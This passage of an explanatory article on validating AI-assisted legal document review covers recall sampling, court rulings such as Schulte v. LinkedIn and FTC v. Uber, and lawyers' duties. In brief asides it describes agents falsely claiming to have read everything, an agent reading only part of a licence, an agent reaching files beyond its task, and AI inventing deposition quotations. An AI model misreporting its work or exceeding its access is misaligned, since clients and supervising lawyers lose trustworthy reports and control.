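Fresh samples don't remove every bias. Suppose a review falls short of its target but has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test by luck. If the team tests it three times, making ineffective changes between tests, the chance that it passes at least once is 49%. The team should report the failed tests along with the one that passed.

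In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) analyse a version of this problem that arises when reviewers work down a ranked list. The review team sets aside a random sample of responsive documents, keeps checking what share of them the review has reached and stops as soon as that share meets the target. On average, this stops the review too early. In their simplest case, with a target of 50%, true recall at the stopping point averages about 45% with ten sample documents and 49.5% with 100.

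The remedy is to require the review to find a larger share of the sample than the target recall. For example, a team that wants 70% recall can set aside ten random responsive documents and continue until the review has found all ten. The chance that the review finds all ten before it reaches 70% recall is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But requiring all ten often keeps reviewers reading long after they have passed 70%. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample usually reduces the total work because it lets the review stop sooner.

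For generative AI, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend validating twice. The team tests the finished prompt on a random sample before the full run, and the person who writes the prompt should not see or code that sample. The team tests again at the end, because new documents may have arrived and people may have changed some of the labels. Ahmadia and colleagues advise using the model's explanations to help find errors but not to replace sampling, since an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

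They suggest testing about 1,000 documents before the run if richness is adequate. With a sample of that size, the opioid study could estimate recall only to within a range of 16 percentage points. At 2% richness, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 responsive documents, and the team would learn little beyond whether the prompt performed very badly.

Grossman and Cormack have a more basic objection to stopping at a recall target. They think recall is useful for comparing methods but can't show whether further review of a particular collection would be worth the effort. Elusion helps estimate that effort. At 1% elusion, a person has to read about 100 random discards to find one more responsive document, which takes about three hours at the opioid team's rate of 30 to 40 documents an hour. That might be worth paying for in a fraud case, but not in a dispute over a month's notice. Finding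 each responsive document costs less if the software can rank the discards so that people read the likeliest ones first.

### What a recall figure leaves out

Recall gives every document the same weight, so a message in which the manager admits the real reason for the dismissal counts as much as the invitation to the meeting. If that message is among the 100,000 discards, a sample of 1,500 has a 1.5% chance of including it. A team can ask the lawyer to note how important each missed document is, but even if none of the 15 missed documents is important, there could still be up to 200 important documents in the discards, by the Rule of Three.

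Overall recall can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The review in the example could miss all 500 documents about a manager's earlier complaints, plus 500 others, and still have a recall of 87.5%. A team that cares about a particular subject or person should separately check a large enough sample of the documents about that subject or person.

The estimate also depends on who codes the sample. Lawyers disagree about relevance, so part of any measured shortfall is disagreement rather than error. Grossman and Cormack estimate that one expert, measured against another, would score about 65% on both recall and precision, and that a majority vote of three experts would score about 75% on both. A recall of 87.5% is very good by this standard, but it may also mean that the assessor and the person who wrote the prompt share an unusual view of the case.

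Small coding errors matter a great deal when nearly all the discards are irrelevant. If a review finds all 7,000 responsive documents, but the lawyer checking it wrongly marks 1% of the irrelevant documents as responsive, the sample of 1,500 will again contain about 15 apparent misses. The team will then estimate recall at 87.5%, as in the example, when it is actually 100%. A second lawyer should therefore read the apparent misses blind, mixed with other documents from the sample. This takes little time because there are so few of them.

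### Testing a memo or a chronology

Sampling works for a classification review because each document has a label that a person can check. A due diligence memo or a chronology has no obvious unit to count. Cameron makes this point about the opioid study, which tested only yes-or-no labels, although lawyers already use the same kind of software to write summaries and chronologies.

A lawyer can still draw a random sample of the memo's statements and check each against its source, which measures something like precision but not recall. The lawyer can look for omissions by sampling the files instead. For example, a lawyer could read 60 contracts at random from a data room of 300 and note anything important that the memo leaves out. If the lawyer finds no omissions, the Rule of Three suggests that at most about 5% of the contracts contain something important that the memo left out. But this test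 misses problems that appear only when someone reads two contracts together. Reading all eight contracts in the Crestview deal would be simpler than sampling them.

Before the real review, a lawyer can plant invented problems in a copy of the files, such as an amendment that gives a customer a new right to end its contract. The lawyer then knows what the memo should contain and can count how many of the planted problems the agent reports. Ten is a realistic number to write for one deal, but the result is very rough. If the agent finds nine, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 55% to nearly 100%. The planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones, and they only cover the kinds of trouble the lawyer thought of. The real review is also a separate run on clean files, where the agent may open different documents and miss different things.

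Repeating a review independently gives an estimate of how many issues were missed, without using invented problems. Two agents, or an agent and an associate, review the same files without seeing each other's work. Suppose the first finds 20 issues, the second finds 18, and 15 of these are the same. The second reviewer found three quarters of the first reviewer's issues. If the second reviewer also found three quarters of all the issues in the files, the total is about 24. The two reviewers found 23 different issues between them, so about one is missing.

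The calculation fails if the reviewers have the same blind spots, as two copies of one model often do. If the files also contained six issues that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would still be 20, 18 and 15, and the estimate would still be 24 instead of 30. The real number of missing issues will therefore usually be higher than the estimate. People with the same training and briefing can also share blind spots, or disagree for reasons that have little to do with the files. In the Irish project, one pair of barristers agreed on 89% of the documents they both read for a request, while a later pair agreed on 56% for the same request. Disagreements show which documents someone should check again, but a third person still has to decide who was right.

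Expert rubrics, like those in Harvey's benchmark, come closest to testing the whole memo, since they can cover omissions, reasoning and advice. But to write one, an expert has to read the files and work out the answer, which is most of the job the lawyer wanted to delegate. That makes a rubric impractical for a single live deal. A firm that does similar deals every month could write rubrics for a few closed matters and test each new model on those matters before using it for clients. The score would measure how well the agent handled them, by the standards of the people who wrote the rubrics. An agent that scores well on eight ordinary supply contracts may still fail on a data room full of loan agreements.

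## Courts, professional duties and responsibility for the result

A team that is satisfied with its own tests may still have to defend the review to an opponent, a judge or the client. US judges have so far applied the rules they developed for keyword searches and TAR. The side that holds the documents chooses how to search them, and a judge usually intervenes only if the other side shows that the method is unreasonable or that the result has gaps. The lawyers for the side that holds the documents are responsible for that choice, whatever software they used.

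### From *Da Silva Moore* to *Schulte*

Many lawyers avoided TAR at first because they doubted that courts would accept it. In 2012 Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first opinion approving it, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. As Peck recalls in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), he allowed TAR in suitable large cases if the lawyers followed a reasonable process, with quality control and an effort proportionate to the case. His later opinions treated TAR as routine and left the choice of method to the side producing the documents.

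In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service accuse the company of monopolising its market. LinkedIn had to search the files of 19 people. On May 15, 2026, it gave the plaintiffs the 25 search strings it would apply to those files and told them it would then filter out non-responsive documents with Relativity's aiR, the generative tool in the Redgrave studies. When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn replied that it had used no training set, that the tool's decisions on responsiveness would be final, and that people would check samples from each category the tool assigned. The tool had 204,444 documents to review.

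The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the search strings and make LinkedIn run the tool on all 19 people's files. They also wanted its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. Beeler refused every request in an order signed on June 30 and entered on July 1.

She noted that the plaintiffs had never argued that any particular search string was too narrow. Two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so reviewing everything would have meant processing several terabytes. Earlier courts had allowed parties to apply search terms before using TAR, and she saw no reason to treat a generative tool differently. But she told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days, and the plaintiffs could return to court with specific objections.

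She refused the figures for two reasons. First, the court's existing order on electronic discovery required each side only to disclose that it would use TAR to filter documents, and LinkedIn had done so. Second, anything more was "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the opponent searched. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that a party must show a specific deficiency in the production to get such discovery. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review.

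Peck calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. But the plaintiffs never objected to that part of the plan, so Beeler did not have to decide whether it was proper. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* adds that the order binds no other court and doesn't describe how LinkedIn would check for privilege. Toal and colleagues say LinkedIn's sampling and validation made its use of the tool defensible, but the plaintiffs never got to see the results.

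### Asking for figures that only the other side has

Beeler's rule has practical advantages. The producing side usually knows its own files best. Elusion and recall depend on who codes the sample, so an opponent who received an elusion estimate could recode the documents, get a different number and start a long dispute about the review instead of the merits of the case. If parties had to hand over every figure they calculated, some might stop calculating them. Demands about how to conduct a review can also be costly. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that prosecutors sometimes insist that companies apply generative AI before narrowing the documents with search terms.

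Only the producing side has the data needed to measure elusion. The employee in the dismissal case can prove a gap if she kept an email from her manager that the company failed to produce. Emails she never saw, such as those between the manager and the head of personnel, may matter most, but she has no way to show that the company missed any.

The burden on LinkedIn also explains one of the two rulings better than the other. Processing terabytes would have been expensive, but LinkedIn was already checking samples and could have reported the results at little expense. But those results would not have addressed the plaintiffs' other complaint, because the samples came only from documents that matched the search strings.

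On July 2, another magistrate judge in the same district, Thomas Hixson, ordered more disclosure in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*. Uber had found about 10% of its documents responsive. It attributed the low rate to broad search terms, while the Commission suspected Uber's reviewers were applying too narrow a standard. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes Hixson's view that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to hand over 300 random, non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive when they first trained its TAR model. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the production deadline was only eleven days away.

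Uber objected that the sample would reveal its lawyers' thinking, which US law protects as work product. Hixson answered that by this reasoning the responsive documents would also be protected, and no review would ever produce any documents. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a 2025 case in which such an order had favored Uber. The court let Uber see samples of its opponents' social media activity, partly because relevance could be subjective.

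The *Schulte* and *Uber* rulings do not directly conflict. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, point out that Beeler relied on the disclosure terms already in force, and that earlier TAR decisions were split on how much a party must reveal. Beeler has also required such figures in another case, ordering the defendants in *Updateme Inc. v. Axel Springer SE* in 2018 to report how many documents they had reviewed and what share were responsive.

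Where no protocol settles the matter, a small random sample like Uber's seems a sensible compromise. A generative tool has no training set, so the sample could come from the documents it rejected. A sample of three hundred documents can reveal a badly written standard, but it is too small to measure recall precisely, and the producing side has to show its opponent some irrelevant and possibly sensitive material.

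### Why missed documents rarely come to light

Few public rulings describe an AI-assisted review that missed documents, and the best-documented recent case involves older software. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, insurers sued the pharmacy chain Walgreens over alleged deceptive trade practices. The insurers applied a technology-assisted review (TAR) model to nearly three million documents, and people then read roughly 103,000 of them. In August 2022 the insurers told the court that their production of fewer than 18,000 documents was "substantially complete".

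Walgreens was suspicious because some of the same insurers had produced about 140,000 documents in a related lawsuit against CVS, another pharmacy chain. It then found documents from that lawsuit that the insurers had not produced in this one. According to *Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee‑Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* (Boehning and Toal, 2026), the insurers admitted that their model had scored the missing documents below its cut-off. They lowered the cut-off and produced more than 280,000 additional documents.

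The court appointed Maura Grossman, the TAR researcher, to investigate. Under her remedy, Walgreens coded samples by the insurers' original definition of responsiveness, and the insurers retrained their model on those decisions alone. This found another 77,003 responsive documents. The set the insurers first called substantially complete was only about 5% of the eventual total.

People caused much of the trouble with the insurers' document productions. eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026) quotes Judge Virginia Kendall's findings that the insurers had narrowed their coding criteria during the review, made simple arithmetic mistakes and failed to read more than 500,000 documents that they had excluded from TAR. She ordered them to pay Walgreens nearly $400,000, the cost of bringing its motion. Walgreens had asked for about $4.1 million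 to cover the whole repair.

Without the CVS lawsuit, Walgreens would have had little more than a suspiciously low number. Most opponents have no second production to compare, many cases settle before anyone looks closely, and even the producing side may not know what it missed.

Invented material is much easier to catch because the lawyer presents it to people who can check it. Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts* reports that in December 2025 a Mississippi court sanctioned a lawyer and client for filing deposition quotations that generative AI had made up. An opponent can compare such a quotation with the transcript, just as it can look up a cited case. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) raises the question of whether lawyers have a duty to identify such misstatements in an opponent's filing.

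Wrongly released documents probably fall somewhere in between. The opponent at least has the document, but the two sides often arrange its return privately, so no court rules on the matter. The small number of reported failures is therefore weak evidence of how often AI reviews go wrong.

### Agreeing on the terms in advance

A court may refuse to order disclosure later, so a party that wants to know how the other side's review performed should ask for that information in the discovery protocol. The protocol is a written agreement or court order that governs how each side searches for and produces electronic documents. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras*, in which the parties agreed to disclose much of what LinkedIn's opponents had tried to get by court order. A magistrate judge entered their protocol on July 7, 2026.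 The table combines the terms in Minerva26's account with those in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026).

| Subject | What the *Cerebras* parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Scope | Disclose any culling before the AI review, such as search terms and date limits |
| Unsuitable files | List the file types that the AI will not analyse, and say how someone will review them |
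| Search terms combined with AI | Discuss the plan, compare document counts and let the other side sample what the terms exclude |
| Software | Name each model, its version and where it runs |
| Instructions | Disclose all prompts, and show any later change within three business days |
| Validation | Sample the rejected documents at 95% confidence, within two percentage points, and expect elusion of no more than 3% |

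A protocol like this gives the producing side a standard to work towards and makes later objections harder. The elusion limit is a weak safeguard by itself, though, because a review can meet it and still have poor recall. A better protocol would also set a recall target.

The disclosure of prompts is the most contentious term. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as work product, as they do protocols for human reviewers, but courts have not yet settled whether prompts, or the explanations a generative tool writes for each document, are protected. As a compromise, a party could disclose the definition of responsiveness and the borderline examples but withhold the lawyer's theory of the case.

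A party that can't get the other side to agree to validation terms may still persuade a judge to require them while the protocol is under discussion. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025) reports that the defendants in *Andersen v. Stability AI* proposed a protocol that didn't mention validation, and the court decided that it should address validation procedures meaningfully. The request for those terms came before any review had failed, so nobody had to prove a deficiency.

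England's rules cover more of this discussion. Its business courts expect parties to discuss their search methods, including TAR, before disclosure begins. In December 2025 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, in *Gormsen v. Meta*, declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery, relying on a law firm's account, says the tribunal accepted AI as a supplement to human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle a case that complex. LinkedIn's plan went further, since people would check only samples of the tool's decisions.

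### What the lawyer has to do

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign each discovery response, certifying after a reasonable inquiry that it complies with the rules. A court must penalise a certification that breaks the rule without substantial justification. The rule doesn't require the lawyer to read every document. When software makes the decisions, the inquiry consists largely of writing and testing the prompt, checking samples and keeping records of this work. A lawyer who signs because the agent reported reading everything would find the certification hard to defend, because such claims are often false.

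Professional rules apply to deals and contract reviews too. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the association's model rules on competence, confidentiality and supervision to generative AI. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate.

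When an agent chooses which files to open, the lawyer also needs the coverage log from the real review. Later state guidance covers agents more fully. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers to oversee a system more closely as its autonomy grows, and to reassess it when its maker updates it or they give it a new kind of task.

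The California guidance also holds lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". A literal reading would rule out LinkedIn's workflow, since nobody planned to review every responsiveness decision. The phrase could also mean that a lawyer must approve the review as a whole after checking samples, but the guidance doesn't mention sampling. Until a court or bar body settles the question, a California lawyer should record why the sample was large enough and what the team did about the errors it found.

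State bars also differ on how to describe supervision. Model Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the conduct of non-lawyers who help them is consistent with the lawyers' own duties. Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), an opinion on contact with clients and potential clients, applies Oregon's version of the rule to agents and recommends that a lawyer approve their autonomous actions. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) explains that Oregon focuses on supervising the company that provides the agent and does not treat the agent as an assistant. California bases the duty to supervise technological agents on competence. Both approaches require the lawyer to understand the product. According to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), Alabama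 considers it a breach of the competence rule to deploy a tool without basic research into how it works and what it can get wrong.

To protect confidentiality, the lawyer should also find out where the documents' text goes, who keeps it and whether anyone can train a model on it before the agent opens any files. Relativity states in its documentation that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which runs its tool, retains no document data, but ComplexDiscovery advises checking such statements against the contract. A court's protective order or a confidentiality agreement with the seller may also restrict which AI services the lawyer can use.

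Using an agent adds the risk that it can access more than it needs. The agent on the Crestview deal needs the deal's data room, but not the law firm's whole document system, where it might find another client's plan to bid for the same company and mention it in the memo. California's guidance tells lawyers to limit an agent's access and forbids them to let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. In discovery, a person should therefore approve the final set of documents before it goes to the opponent.

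### When privileged documents go out by mistake

Suppose the agent in the dismissal case mistakes the company's lawyer for a sales manager, and the company produces an email in which she advises on the dismissal. The company may still have privilege over the email. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case doesn't waive privilege if the company took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

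The company can ask for the email back under Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The opponent must then promptly return, set aside or destroy it, and can't use it until the judge resolves any dispute. The company should also look for other emails that the same mistake affected.

What counts as reasonable steps is less certain. The explanatory note to Rule 502 says that screening with advanced analytical software may qualify, depending on the circumstances. But the note predates generative AI, and a judge could well ask whether the team gave the agent a list of the company's lawyers and tested its decisions on privilege. A separate search for those lawyers' names takes little effort and would catch the email in this example.

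A court order under Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection, because it can provide that a disclosure in the case is not a waiver, even if the team's precautions were unreasonable. The order also applies in other federal and state proceedings, while a private agreement binds only the parties that made it. The *Cerebras* protocol includes this protection. The order doesn't cover documents that are merely embarrassing or commercially sensitive. The opponent will also still have read whatever was disclosed, so a team with such an order still has good reason to check for privilege before producing documents.

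### Who answers for a missed issue in a deal

No judge supervises due diligence, so a missed clause usually goes unnoticed until it costs somebody money. Suppose the Crestview memo omits the licence that stops being exclusive after the sale, and the licensor later grants the same rights to a competitor. The buyer bears the loss first. It may have a claim against the seller if the purchase agreement promised that no such clause existed. But many agreements exclude claims over problems the seller disclosed, and sometimes everything in the data room counts as disclosed, whether or not the buyer's lawyers read it.

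The buyer may then seek compensation from its law firm. In a US malpractice claim, it generally has to show that the firm took less care than a reasonably competent lawyer would have, and that this caused the loss. To prove causation, it might show that it would have negotiated a lower price had it known about the clause. The firm can't shift responsibility to the agent, and its contract with the software vendor may limit what it can recover from the vendor. An omission doesn't automatically prove negligence, since careful lawyers miss things too. Much would depend on what the firm asked the agent to do and how it checked the work.

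The firm and the buyer can agree on a narrower review, for example by having people read only contracts worth more than $500,000. US professional rules allow such limits if they are reasonable and the client gives informed consent, so the buyer should know which contracts only an agent will read before it accepts the lower price. California's guidance says that lawyers must consider telling clients how they intend to use AI and what the risks are. US rules also generally forbid a firm from limiting its malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice about that agreement.

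If the buyer sues, the coverage log becomes evidence. It could help the firm show that the agent read the licence in full and that lawyers checked a sensible sample of its work. But if the log shows that the agent read only 6 of the licence's 41 pages and nobody followed up, it would be the buyer's strongest evidence.
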